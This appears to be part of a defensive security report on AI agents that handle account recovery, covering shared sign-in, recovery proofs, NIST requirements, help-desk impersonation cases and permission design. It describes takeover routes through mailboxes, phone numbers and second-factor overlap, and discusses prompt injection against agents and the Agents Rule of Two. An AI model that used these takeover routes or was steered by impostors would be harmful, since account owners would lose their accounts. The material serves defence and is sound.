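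None of the participants fully understood their own set-up, and they underestimated how important their email accounts and devices were. One was surprised that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone". Some did not know whether they used shared sign-in and had to check their account settings. They generally left two-factor authentication off unless a service required it, even on email accounts that gave access to many of their other accounts, and some protected those email accounts with a reused password.

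The sample was small, with 20 people recruited through a university-linked research platform and posters on two campuses. Their average age was 25.5, and 12 described themselves as interested in information security. People with less interest would probably know less, so this bias strengthens the finding. The interviews are weaker evidence of how common any one setting is.

Some interview participants had the opposite problem and were locked out of their own accounts. One had moved abroad and lost an old phone number, and could not get into two email accounts for 30 days. Another changed phones and lost access to an account for two months. *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (Radomirović, 2025) makes the general point that missing links lock people out of important accounts, just as surplus links let intruders in. An operator who responds to an alarming graph by deleting every recovery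 link will lock out more of the people a recovery agent is meant to help.

### Whether shared sign-in is still a net gain

Shared sign-in lets one compromised account open others, but so does the alternative for most people, a password at every site, because people reuse passwords. One interviewee used the same password everywhere despite knowing the risk, because "convenience wins out". When one site leaks a reused password, the person's accounts at every other site with that password are open too, even though those sites never agreed to trust the one that leaked it.

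Someone who joined all 95 services in the 2018 study with the Facebook button would certainly have a password at only two, so a thief who learned that person's usual password could not use it at the other 93. Ghasemisharif and colleagues cite this figure to show how much shared sign-in adds to an intruder's reach, since control of the Facebook account would open nearly all of the services. But if that person had registered everywhere with one reused password, a leak at the least careful of the 95 would have been enough to open the rest.

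Relying sites also get a better login than many would build themselves. Bhardwaj and Sastry found passkey support at 20% of the top 100 sites and only 6.9% of those ranked between 50,000 and 100,000, but any site with a Google button lets customers use the passkey they have at Google. According to the same study, however, the site cannot tell whether Google checked a passkey, a password or a code sent by text message.

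If a person has 20 accounts, each with a 1% chance of takeover in a given year, they lose 0.2 accounts a year on average. If all 20 are instead behind one provider account with a 0.2% chance of takeover, the average falls to 0.04, although one takeover now means losing all 20 at once. These numbers are invented, but for any number of accounts, shared sign-in reduces the expected loss as long as the provider account is harder to take over than a typical site's account. A recovery agent that raised the provider's risk from 0.2% to more than 1% would cancel the benefit, even if passwords and passkeys worked perfectly.

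The comparison also depends on who runs the mailbox. Most sites that use passwords will reset them by email, so anyone who controls the mailbox can already open those accounts. If the same company provides both the mailbox and the shared sign-in, as Google does for many people, the sign-in adds little reach, although an intruder who uses it leaves fewer traces than one who resets passwords. If the sign-in provider does not run the mailbox, as with Facebook, the sign-in adds a second account that can open the others. A shared sign-in does not always replace the password, since 27 of the 29 websites in the 2018 test let a person have both.

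Shared sign-in probably leaves most people safer, because they would otherwise reuse passwords. That benefit depends on the provider's recovery process being about as hard to fool as its login. A company that hands recovery to an AI agent risks making it easier to fool, which would expose every site that accepts the company's accounts.

### What the operator can and cannot see

An identity provider knows a useful part of the graph. It knows each account's recovery methods, whether two-factor authentication is on, and which relying sites the person has agreed to share information with. It can also record each time it issues a token to one of those sites. From these records it can count, for each account, the sites that would accept someone who had wrongly recovered it. A company with several connected products, such as Meta, can add the links between them.

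The upper end of that count is more useful than the average, because an agent's mistake does the most damage on the accounts with the most links. The provider can also check by hand which relying sites are themselves identity providers, as the 2018 study did for its list, and mark the accounts that lead to one.

The provider sees little beyond that. It does not know whether the printing site also accepts a password, whether the tax service still requires its hardware key, or what a person keeps in either account. It cannot see the links created when other companies accept its data as proof of identity, as Apple did with the card digits that Amazon exposed. It knows the address it sends a recovery link to, but not how well the owner protects that mailbox or who else can recover it. Hammann and colleagues make the same criticism of check-up tools such as Google's, which cover only the part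 of a person's set-up connected to Google.

Only the owner has access to most of the rest. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, proposes building a person's account access graph automatically from their email archives and the data exports that privacy laws entitle them to. Such a tool could help customers find their own weak points. A provider that collected the results would hold a record of the easiest way into each customer's accounts, and would have to protect it at least as well as the accounts.

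For the parts it cannot see, the provider can follow the pessimistic rule from the 2024 scoring study and treat every unknown mailbox as weak and every relying site as fully open. This overstates the harm for some accounts, but counting only confirmed links would miss the kind of connection through which Honan lost a year and a half of photographs. The provider would also have to repeat the count regularly because, as Radomirović notes, companies add and remove login and recovery options and people rearrange their accounts. A graph that was accurate when the agent launched will gradually go out of date.

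## Deciding what proof recovery requires

An operator can use an account access graph to see how much damage a wrong recovery could do, and then has to decide what proof a locked-out person must give to get the account back. An AI agent can ask for proof and explain how to supply it, but it cannot make weak proof stronger. A six-digit code is the same evidence whether an agent or a web form asks for it.

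| Proof | What it shows | How it fails | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security question | The person knows a fact about the owner | Others guess the answer or look it up | Many owners forget their answers |
| Emailed link | The person can read the owner's mail | An intruder in the mailbox gets the account too | No help to someone who has lost the mailbox |
| Text message | The person controls the phone number | The phone company moves the number to an impostor | No help after a change of number |
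| Backup code | The person has something the service gave the owner | A thief finds the stored copy | The owner must keep it safe for years |
| Trusted device | The request comes from a device the owner has used | A thief, partner or housemate uses the device | No help if losing the device caused the lockout |
| Recovery contact | Somebody the owner chose will pass on a code | An impostor deceives the contact, or the contact is the impostor | The owner must choose a contact in advance and be able to reach them |
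| Identity document and face check | The person looks like the holder of the document | Forged documents, faked video, or no record to compare with | The owner must reveal a legal name and a face |
| Staff judgement | The person's story convinced someone | An impostor's story can be convincing too | Long waits and uneven decisions |

Most forms of proof depend on something the owner set up before the lockout. Identity documents and staff judgement seem to avoid that, which makes them attractive for people who have lost everything else. However, the service may have nothing to compare the evidence with. A passport can show that its holder is Jane Smith, but not that she opened an account called "mountainpics" if the service never asked for her name. Checking people face to face does not exclude fraud, but IDPro judges it much harder to attack on a large scale than a purely online process.

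### Answers from memory

Google once relied on security questions for account recovery, and its records made possible the first large real-world test of them. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) examined how easily attackers could guess the answers and how well owners remembered them. The data covered hundreds of millions of questions and answers from millions of recovery claims, according to Google (2015).

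Answers to security questions were far easier to guess than the passwords people choose, partly because many people had lied. They hoped that invented answers would be harder to guess, but the inventions were so predictable that they were easier to guess.

Owners also forgot their answers. When Google asked for a favourite food, 74% of people answered correctly after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year, according to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*. About 40% of English-speaking users in the US could not recall their answers when they needed them, according to a passage of the study reproduced by Dice (2015), a careers site. Security questions therefore block many owners and still let in people who are good at guessing.

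The study is more than ten years old, and few large sites still reset a password just because someone answers a security question correctly. But an AI agent could bring the method back without anyone deciding to. An agent whose operator tells it to judge whether a caller owns an account will probably ask when they opened it, what they last posted or who their friends are. These are also security questions, and a public profile may contain the answers.

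### The mailbox as a master key

Most recovery depends on email. *Email as a Master Key* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2018) examined the 500 most visited websites and found 239 where the researchers could create an account and recover it. Of these, 213 (89.1%) would reset a password for anyone who could read the owner's mail. Some also required a username that the mailbox did not reveal, or blocked logins from an unfamiliar place. That left 194 of the 239 sites (81.1%) where access to the mailbox was enough to get into the account. The researchers ignored two-factor authentication because sites left it off by default and few people turned it on.

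The financial sites were the exception, since none of them reset a password by email alone. Shared sign-in was offered by 136 of the sites, and people who use it recover their access at the identity provider.

*The 2FA Illusion*, a newer study by Wang, Arora and Reiter, suggests that little has changed. Between August and October 2024, they tested 50 major websites in six industries by creating accounts and pretending to forget the password, first without two-factor authentication and then with it. Without it, access to the mailbox alone was enough to recover accounts at 44 of 49 sites (89.8%), and access to text messages alone was enough at 31 (63.3%). Security questions had almost disappeared. Li and colleagues had found 11 sites that accepted an answer alone, while in 2024 only one site used a question, and it also required access to the mailbox. The two studies chose their sites differently,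 so the rise from 81.1% to 89.8% does not establish a trend, but email clearly remains a standard way to recover an account.

Thirty-three of the 50 sites offered two-factor authentication. Even with it switched on, 21 of them (63.6%) let a person reset the password with a single proof, and 18 accepted email alone. A new password does not open such an account by itself, because the site still asks for the second proof at the next login. But an attacker can get in if the reset and the second proof depend on the same thing. For example, if a site requires a password and a texted code but also lets people reset the password by text message, anyone who controls the phone number can obtain both. Wang and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind at major sites, which they did not name.

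An operator has to check for the same overlap before adding an AI agent to the recovery process. An agent that asks for an emailed code and then for a link sent to the same mailbox has asked for the same proof twice. The researchers did not contact support staff at any site, so their figures exclude recovery through support, which is the route an agent would take over.

Li and colleagues also proposed that mail providers hold back the contents of a recovery email until the reader supplies a second proof, and deliver all other mail normally. They estimated that recovery messages make up about 0.4% of email, so users would seldom face the extra step. They built a working version with open-source mail software, but a site that sends recovery emails can't assume that the recipient's mail provider has a similar safeguard.

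### Familiar browsers and waiting periods

A service can also compare a recovery request's browser, internet address and other details with the owner's past logins to calculate a risk score. If the request looks ordinary, recovery goes ahead. If it looks unusual, the service asks for more proof, and if it looks like an attack, the service may refuse. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how large services do this.

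They began with Google, setting up four accounts and trying to recover them between October 2021 and March 2022 from known and unknown browsers and internet addresses. Google made recovery harder when either was unknown, for instance by asking for an old password or requiring the person to pick a matching number on their phone instead of just tapping.

In one case, the owner of an account with two-factor authentication could no longer read their mail. From a known browser, they could confirm the phone number on file and give a new email address. Google then notified the account and waited 48 hours before sending a reset link to the new address, so that the real owner could stop the process. Google did not offer this option from an unknown browser, which made recovery impossible. The known browser made a slower, more lenient process reasonable, although it did not prove who the person was.

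In early 2023, Büttner and colleagues tested four other services, using the Tor browser, which hides a person's location, to imitate a suspicious visitor. LinkedIn consistently added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. Amazon sometimes did, in a pattern the researchers could not explain. Dropbox and the games shop GOG treated suspicious and ordinary visitors alike. The researchers ranked the extra checks by how much they would hinder someone who already controlled the owner's mailbox. A CAPTCHA ranked lowest because a patient person can solve it, questions about the owner came next, and a second factor set up in advance ranked highest.

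Google's process sometimes changed from one day to the next for the same account, so these results describe how such systems behaved, not what Google requires now. None of the three services that varied their checks told users so. Google's failure message came closest, advising people to try again from a familiar device and Wi-Fi network. An AI agent could give that advice at the start of the conversation, since it helps owners and is of little use to an impostor who has neither.

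### Accounts with passkeys

Passkeys remove the weaknesses of passwords from ordinary sign-in, but people still lose the devices that hold them. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) compares passkeys that stay on one device with passkeys that a company such as Apple or Google copies to a person's other devices. Device-bound passkeys offer no easy recovery after a loss. Synced passkeys reduce the risk of a lockout, though how much depends on how many devices hold the key. They also make the Apple or Google account another master key, because whoever recovers that account may get the passkeys too.

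Sites that added passkeys have mostly kept their old recovery methods. Of the 50 sites that Wang and colleagues tested, none relied solely on passkeys and none accepted a passkey as proof for resetting a password. An emailed link may therefore still open the account of a customer who signs in with a passkey. Rao and Sonkeri (2025), in *Lost & Found*, audited recovery at 22 popular sites and found at least one weakness at each. The weaknesses ranged from not using the second factor during recovery to not sending alerts, so an intruder could not necessarily take over accounts at all 22. The researchers recommended that sites always require two proofs for recovery and let people use any login method they have registered as one of them.

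Recovery also has to work for an owner when an intruder already has access to the account. *A Framework for Abusability Analysis* (2025) examines 19 services with passkeys from the viewpoint of people whose intruder is a partner or relative. In the worst cases, the intruder kept access and the victim could not secure the account again. In a 2026 follow-up study, Cornell University researchers asked 31 people to find and remove a passkey that an attacker had added, according to ThreatCluster's *Passkeys Pose Increased Risks for Domestic Abuse Survivors*. Fame Systems reported that most could not tell that anyone had added a passkey, and that those who suspected something still failed to remove it without help.

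A recovery often ends with a new passkey on a new phone. If the agent has let in the wrong person, the owner may regain the account and change the password but never notice the extra passkey, so the operator should ask for more proof before registering a new passkey than before sending a link to the address on file.

### What NIST requires at each level

NIST sorts logins into three assurance levels. The lowest requires one proof, the middle requires two, and the highest also requires a hardware-protected key that nobody can copy. NIST ranks identity checks on a separate scale, and the top level requires the person to appear in person. NIST rewrote its rules on recovery and notification for the July 2025 edition, according to its *Change Log*.

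At the lowest login level, one recovery code is enough, whether the owner saved it earlier or the service sends it to the owner or a trusted contact. The middle level has the requirements already described for accounts with two-factor protection. At the highest level, the requirements depend on how the owner's identity was first checked. If the owner attended in person, the service must compare their face or another physical feature with the sample it took that day. If the check was less strict, the middle level's requirements apply.

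Under that last provision, someone other than the owner could recover an account with a saved code and a code sent by email, even though the owner signs in with a key that nobody can copy. NIST sets a minimum, and an operator whose accounts open many others has good reason to require more.

The NIST rules on notification are stricter than common practice. A service must support at least two notification addresses for each account and notify all non-postal addresses of a recovery. It must also send a letter if the account is at the highest login level, or if the only non-postal address on file is the one that received the recovery code. Otherwise, an intruder with access to the owner's email could use the code and delete the warning. Each notice must explain how to object to the recovery.

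A notice protects an account only if its owner understands it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that earlier research had mostly focused on whether people recognise alerts about their own logins, and little on whether an alert about a stranger's login makes them act. Together with the passkey findings, this is a reason not to accept weak proof on the assumption that the owner will object in time. NIST accepts that recovery may involve long waits but does not require a delay. An operator that relies on notices should add a delay, as Google did with its 48 hours.

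### The human baseline

Companies have often given callers access to other people's accounts. The best-documented case involves Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, which hired the IT company Cognizant to run its staff help desk from 2013 to 2023. Hackers broke into Clorox's network in 2023, and Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025, claiming $380 million in damage, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel, 2025).

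Clorox says help desk agents had clear instructions to send anyone who needed a new password to MyID, its own verification tool, and never to reset a password without establishing who was asking, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). They also had to notify people after a reset. The lawsuit includes partial transcripts in which a caller says they have no password and the agent offers to provide one, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). The agent did not ask for an employee number or a manager's name.

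According to the complaint, as described in a press report reposted by CISO2CISO, besides giving the caller a password, the agent reset the employee's access to Okta, which provides single sign-on for companies, and then reset the second factor for Microsoft's services several times. The caller also allegedly asked to change the phone number that received the employee's codes, and the agent never sent the emails that should have alerted the employee and the employee's manager. If this is accurate, one unverified caller got past every barrier to the company's internal systems because the same help desk could remove all of them.

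These are a plaintiff's allegations, and Clorox chose which parts of the calls to publish. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services and says it performed them reasonably. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

Similar attacks have hit companies other than Clorox. Press reports traced the September 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts to a call to its help desk, and MGM later estimated the cost at about $100 million. The chairman of Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that the hackers who had disrupted its business that spring got in through impersonation involving a third party.

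An AI agent would avoid some of what allegedly went wrong at Clorox if its operator connected it to a tool that performs a reset only after MyID has confirmed the caller and sends the notices every time. This advantage comes from ordinary software, which a company could also give to human staff. Where the software lacks the check, as at Instagram, an agent is no safer than the Clorox help desk.

No published study appears to have tested human staff and an AI agent against the same impostors, so claims that one is harder to fool are largely guesswork. The closest recent test, *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS* (2026), describes a password recovery chatbot for a university system and reports on 1,568 simulated sessions. A one-time code check correctly verified 97.1% of the legitimate sessions, so roughly one honest student in 35 would have failed. Another component watched for floods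 of reset requests and caught 87.3% of them, with no false alarms even during a simulated rush at the start of term, but it missed attackers who spread their requests over several sources. The test included no impostor who tried to persuade the chatbot, so it is evidence about the software around an agent and not about the agent's judgement.

An impostor who calls a help desk occupies one employee for several minutes, and the next employee may give a different answer. But a gap in an AI agent's requirements is open to every caller at once, as it was at Instagram. The choice of proof therefore matters more for an agent than for a help desk, where slower calls give some protection against a bad rule.

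### Impostors and locked-out owners

Any stricter rule will also turn away some owners. More than half of them would have failed the favourite-food question after a year, and Google refuses unknown browsers, which shuts out an owner whose only computer has broken.

Owners in that position often want to speak to a human but can't reach one. Plaintiffs in the 2024 class action against Meta made this complaint, as did some of the Instagram victims in 2026. Rao and Sonkeri explain that companies avoid human help because it is expensive, does not scale and may force people to reveal their legal identity. Human help also does not solve the problem of proof. A sympathetic employee with no better evidence than the agent can only guess, and the Clorox transcripts suggest how such guesses can go wrong. Staff are useful where they can examine evidence that the agent cannot, or arrange for someone to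 appear in person.

A wrong refusal is also easier to correct than a wrong recovery. A refused owner can try again later with better proof, as long as the service keeps the account intact. After a wrong recovery, the intruder may have read messages, erased photos and entered other accounts before anyone notices. This favours caution when the evidence is doubtful, but only if a refusal is temporary. A permanent lockout from a mailbox can make someone lose their accounts at dozens of other sites, which is as serious as many takeovers.

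Operators can reduce both errors by collecting proofs before anyone needs them. NIST advises services to encourage people to keep at least two separate ways of signing in, and requires services to let people register at least two recovery addresses. Services that offer recovery contacts should remind owners once a year to review the list. However, each additional method also gives attackers another way in, and a contact chosen during a marriage may be the wrong person after it ends.

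Another approach is to give a recovered account back in stages. Authsignal's *Account recovery is the identity industry's most overlooked challenge* suggests limiting what people can do immediately after a recovery that relied on a fallback method, for example by giving them read-only access. Authsignal sells authentication software, but the idea doesn't depend on its products. An identity provider could do something similar by restoring the owner's mail at once and blocking sign-ins to other sites for two days. An honest owner would find the delay annoying but tolerable, and an intruder would lose the time when the stolen account is most useful.

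### Matching the proof to what the account opens

Companies commonly decide how much proof to require for account recovery based on what the account contains. Banks require more proof than newspapers because a bank account holds money. This measure is misleading for an identity provider, because an account that contains only a name and a profile picture may give access to a shop, a tax service and a mailbox. NIST's recovery rules do not correct for this, since they depend on how the person signs in and how the service first checked their identity, not on how many other sites accept the account for sign-in.

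The proof required for recovery should depend on what the account opens as well as what it holds. Two customers of the same provider might each have a password and nothing valuable stored there. The first has never used the provider to sign in to other sites, so a link to the email address on file is reasonable, because a mistake would expose one nearly empty account. The second uses the provider to sign in to 40 sites, one of which is itself an identity provider. For this customer, the agent should require two independent proofs, notify every address on file and wait 48 hours before restoring sign-ins to other sites.

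The proofs must also come from outside the accounts that the provider account opens. If the second customer's recovery mailbox accepts the provider's shared sign-in, the two accounts can open each other, and the emailed code adds no independent proof. The provider can check for this when it knows the mailbox accepts its sign-in.

Requiring more proof from customers with more linked sites is hardest on those who depend most on the account. Somebody with 40 linked sites suffers more from a lockout than somebody with none, and needs more proof to end it. The provider can address this by requiring customers to set up a backup code or another device before they link a second or third site, while they are still signed in. Some will find this irritating and create a separate password at the site instead, which may be less secure if they reuse passwords.

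The provider can count only the links it can see, so a few broad classes of account will work better than a precise score. An account with no known links can have the lightest requirement, an account with ordinary links a stronger one, and an account that opens a mailbox or another identity provider the strictest. Owners who cannot meet the requirement for their class should be able to reach a staff member, who can examine other evidence but may not accept less proof than the agent would.

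## Choosing which actions the agent may take

An agent will sometimes accept proof from the wrong person, so the operator also has to decide what the agent may do with an account once it has accepted someone's proof. Giving the agent fewer permissions reduces the harm a wrong decision can do.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They drew the principles from experience because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. The principles are still in use, and Levchenko (2017) reprinted them in *CSE 127* for a university course on computer security. Four of them apply directly to a recovery agent.

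### Four principles from 1975

Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions they need to do their job. A recovery agent's job is to get an owner back to the normal sign-in page. It needs to start password resets, but not to read messages, edit profiles or export data. An operator that connects the agent to the support staff's console may give it all of these permissions. Least privilege also helps investigators when someone misuses a permission, because they need to examine only the programs that hold it.

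Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that mistakes in such a system get noticed because legitimate users are locked out and complain. If a system instead allows access unless a rule forbids it, legitimate users can still get in when a rule breaks, so they don't notice the mistake. That may be why Instagram's missing email check lasted for weeks. A reset tool should therefore send a link only after the address comparison has returned a match, so that no link goes out if the comparison never runs.

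Complete mediation requires a check of authority at every access. A person may begin a recovery chat about one account and then ask about another, and proof for the first does not cover the second. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. An agent's conversation history has the same problem, because it may still contain "identity confirmed" after the owner has objected to the recovery. Each tool therefore has to look up the account's current state itself.

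Separation of privilege means that a lock should need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use this for safe-deposit boxes. It is also useful in account recovery, where deception is the main threat.

A fifth principle, open design, is that security should not depend on secret instructions. Strangers can talk to a recovery agent as often as they like and may work out its rules, so the rules have to work even against people who know them.

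### The confused deputy

A recovery agent uses the provider's authority on behalf of a stranger who may have none. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, in a similar position at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the records.

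The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it could not show whose authority it was using for each task. The compiler could not simply refuse to write to any file in the system directory, because some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive one.

Hardy also observed that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. A recovery agent's tools can become unsafe in the same way. A tool that sends reset links is safe while it can use only the address on file. If a developer later lets it accept a different address, to help people who have lost their mailbox, the tool becomes dangerous even though the agent's model and instructions have not changed. An operator should therefore review all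 of an agent's tools whenever it expands what one of them can do.

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a ticket for the debugging file, and could not have supplied one for the billing file. In account recovery, once a person passes an identity check, software could issue a single-use ticket for one action on one account, such as registering a new phone. If a stranger persuaded the agent to try the same action on somebody else's account, the agent would have no ticket for it. The ticket would not help if the stranger had passed the check with stolen codes.

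Tickets also cover a case that the standard advice does not. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* that a tool working for a person use that person's own authority. For example, a tool that reads a user's code could have the user log in through OAuth. A locked-out person cannot log in, so the operator has to create a narrow permission for them in some other way.

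### Six actions in order of harm

The table lists six recovery actions, from least to most harmful if the person asking is an impostor. Where the agent may only request an action, it fills in the details, but approval depends on something else, such as a software check of the proof, a staff member's decision or a waiting period.

| Action | Harm if the person is an impostor | Agent's role | Reason |
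|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the process | Almost none | Do it | A public help page gives the same information |
| Show masked contact details | Hints about the owner's mailbox or phone | Do it, after software has masked them | The owner needs to know where to look for a code |
| Send a reset to an address already on file | An unwanted message to the owner | Do it | Only someone who can read that mailbox benefits |
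| Add a new address | A takeover, once a reset goes there | Request it | Owners do lose mailboxes, but the new address can receive every later reset |
| Remove a second factor | A takeover by anyone who has the password | Request it | Owners do lose phones, but this may be the last barrier |
| Open a session | Immediate control of the account | Never touch it | A rightful owner can use the sign-in page |

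Masked details can still help an intruder. In 2012, four digits of a card number helped intruders get into Mat Honan's accounts. The operator should show only as much of the address as the owner needs to recognise it. Its software should mask the details before they reach the model, because the model may give a stranger any detail it reads.

The tool that sends resets should take only the account as input, so that the agent cannot send a reset to an address an impostor supplies. An impostor can then do little except annoy the owner with repeated messages, and a limit on resets per account would prevent that.

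An agent has no good reason to open a session. After recovery, a person can enter their new password on the sign-in page, where the usual checks, including any second factor, still apply. A session opened by the agent would skip those checks, and at an identity provider it could also give access to other sites.

Actions that take access away need separate rules. Someone who has lost a phone may want the service to block it at once. NIST advises services to accept such a report with only one remaining proof that the person owns the account, and allows a temporary suspension that the owner can later reverse by signing in another way. An agent could reasonably do this itself, but it should still ask for the one proof, because otherwise any stranger could use it to lock owners out.

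### Why one party should not control both the address and the reset

A password reset is safe to automate because the link goes to an address the owner chose. Anyone who can both add an address and request a reset can send the link to their own address and take full control of the account. Both steps may look normal in the records, because the address was on file when the link was sent.

This applies to staff as well as to the agent and the person in the chat, as the Clorox allegations illustrate. Dividing the steps between two AI agents adds little protection if both use the same model and read the same conversation, because a story that convinces one will probably convince the other. The second key has to be something a conversation cannot supply, such as a backup code.

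The operator can check the other actions by working out which combinations allow a takeover. An intruder who starts with nothing needs a changed email address and a password reset to take over an account without two-factor authentication. If the account has a second factor, the intruder also needs it removed. An intruder who can already read the owner's mail does not need the address changed. An agent that can send resets by itself should therefore not decide on address changes or second-factor removals, and the proof for removing a second factor must not come from the mailbox.

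Google puts a delay between some of these steps. According to Google's *Change the phone number on your account & how it's used*, it may be a week before a new phone number can confirm a sensitive action such as a password change. A newly accepted recovery contact also cannot help with recovery for seven days. According to Google's *Set up recovery options*, after someone changes their recovery details, Google may keep sending codes to the old ones for seven days, so an owner can take the account back from an intruder who has changed them.

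### The same action on different accounts

Many other systems accept an identity provider's decisions about who people are, which makes it an identity chokepoint. The harm from an action there depends on what else the account gives access to. Suppose an agent's requests lead to 10,000 new addresses in a month, and one in 1,000 goes to an impostor. If none of the accounts gives access to anything else, intruders get ten accounts. If each also gives access to an account at each of 40 linked sites, they get 410, even though the agent is equally accurate.

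The operator can therefore set the agent's permissions using the same three account classes that determine how much proof recovery requires. The waiting times in this table are judgements and do not come from any standard.

| What the account opens | Reset to an address on file | New address, or removal of a second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else that the provider knows of | Agent does it | Software approves after the required proof and 48 hours |
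| Ordinary linked sites | Agent does it, and sign-ins to linked sites resume after 48 hours | Software approves after two independent proofs and a week |
| A mailbox or another identity provider | Agent requests it, and software asks for a second proof first | Staff approve after two independent proofs and a week |

The agent can be allowed to carry out a reset to the address on file alone for one customer but need more proof for another. Software should look up the class that applies to the customer at each request, because the customer may have linked an important site since the last request.

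Treating accounts differently can show an impostor which ones are valuable. If the agent tells one stranger that a link is on its way and another that a specialist must approve the request, the second learns that the account is worth more effort. The agent can avoid this by telling everyone at first that the service will reply through the contact details on file.

### Waiting periods and notices

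Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed* explains that a recovery delay gives the owner time to respond to a notice. According to Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?*, a sign-in method that someone has removed keeps working for 30 days before Microsoft deletes it. An owner who is away for a week could miss a 48-hour wait but probably not a 30-day one.

The longer wait also burdens honest owners. In *Account locked due to 30-day security info update*, Azab (2026) wrote on Microsoft's forum that a change of contact details had blocked access to important services for 30 days, and offered previous passwords and device details as proof of ownership. If Winnie-B (2025), a forum moderator, was right in telling another customer that nobody can override the hold, no employee could have helped Azab. Such a rule also prevents an impostor from persuading an employee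 to lift the hold. An AI agent should not be able to shorten a wait either, since an impostor can claim to be in a hurry as easily as an owner can.

Silence at the end of a waiting period is ambiguous. An owner who has lost access to their mailbox will not answer a notice sent there, but neither will an owner who is on holiday while an impostor tries to take the account. A provider that treats silence as consent grants access because it found no reason to refuse, which is contrary to fail-safe defaults. The waiting period should therefore be required in addition to proof, not instead of it.

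The notice also has to go somewhere the requester does not control. When someone adds a new way of signing in, NIST requires the service to send the notice by a route independent of the one used to add it. According to Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action*, a person can approve a sensitive action only with a device or security key that has been on the account for at least seven days, so an intruder cannot register a phone and use it to approve another change the same day.

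### Human approval and its limits

OWASP recommends that a human approve high-impact actions before software carries them out. In its examples, the human is usually the user, for example someone who reads a draft email before sending it. A recovery agent's user may be an impostor, so asking that user to confirm adds no protection. The approver has to be a staff member, or the account owner replying through a contact method that was on the account before the request.

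Staff approval is a weaker safeguard when there are many requests and nearly all are genuine. Suppose staff receive 500 requests a day, of which five are fraudulent. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and may not hear about the five mistakes until the account owners complain. At five minutes each, the requests take about 42 hours of work a day, so managers have a reason to speed up reviews.

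*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) warns that agents' confident, polished explanations have misled human operators into approving harmful actions. In account recovery, the agent's summary may repeat an impostor's false story and make it more convincing. Reviewers should instead see the evidence itself, such as which codes matched, how long a device has been on the account and what else the account gives access to.

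The operator can also reduce the number of reviews. Software can reject requests with missing proof before they reach staff, and staff can concentrate on the accounts that give access to the most other accounts. Adding known fake requests to the queue would show how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who has half a minute and only the agent's summary adds delay but little protection.

### Two checklists for AI agents

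Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) appeared less than five months before the company announced its support assistant. It is a rule for limiting the damage from prompt injection, and applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
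- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only with human approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is a travel assistant that reads the web and holds a customer's private information, so it must ask a human before it makes a booking or pays a deposit.

Simon Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available, because filters have not been reliable. He cited *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and most failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who could keep adjusting their approach. Human attackers in a contest with 500 participants beat all 12. A recovery agent faces similar conditions, because an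 impostor can try again.

A recovery agent handles untrusted input as soon as a stranger writes to it. Explaining the recovery process doesn't give it access to private data or sensitive systems, or a way to change them or leak data. If the agent shows contact details and the model sees the full address, it holds private data while talking to a possible attacker. Masking the details before the model sees them removes most of that risk. A reset changes something on a sensitive system, but the link can go only to the owner's address. Meta accepts a similar arrangement for an email assistant that may write only to trusted recipients.

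Adding an address or removing a second factor involves all three properties, so the rule, like the table of actions, requires an outside check. The rule would also let an agent open a session with human approval. The table forbids this because a reviewer's mistake would give an impostor immediate control, and the owner does not need the agent to open the session.

The rule is also too loose for account recovery because it applies only within a single session. A stranger could ask for a new address on Monday, then start a new conversation on Thursday and ask for a reset. The limits therefore have to apply to the account over time, across conversations.

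Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive permissions. This limit matters because the Instagram attackers apparently did not need prompt injection. The Instagram tool seems to have had all three properties, and the email comparison that would have served as its outside check was missing.

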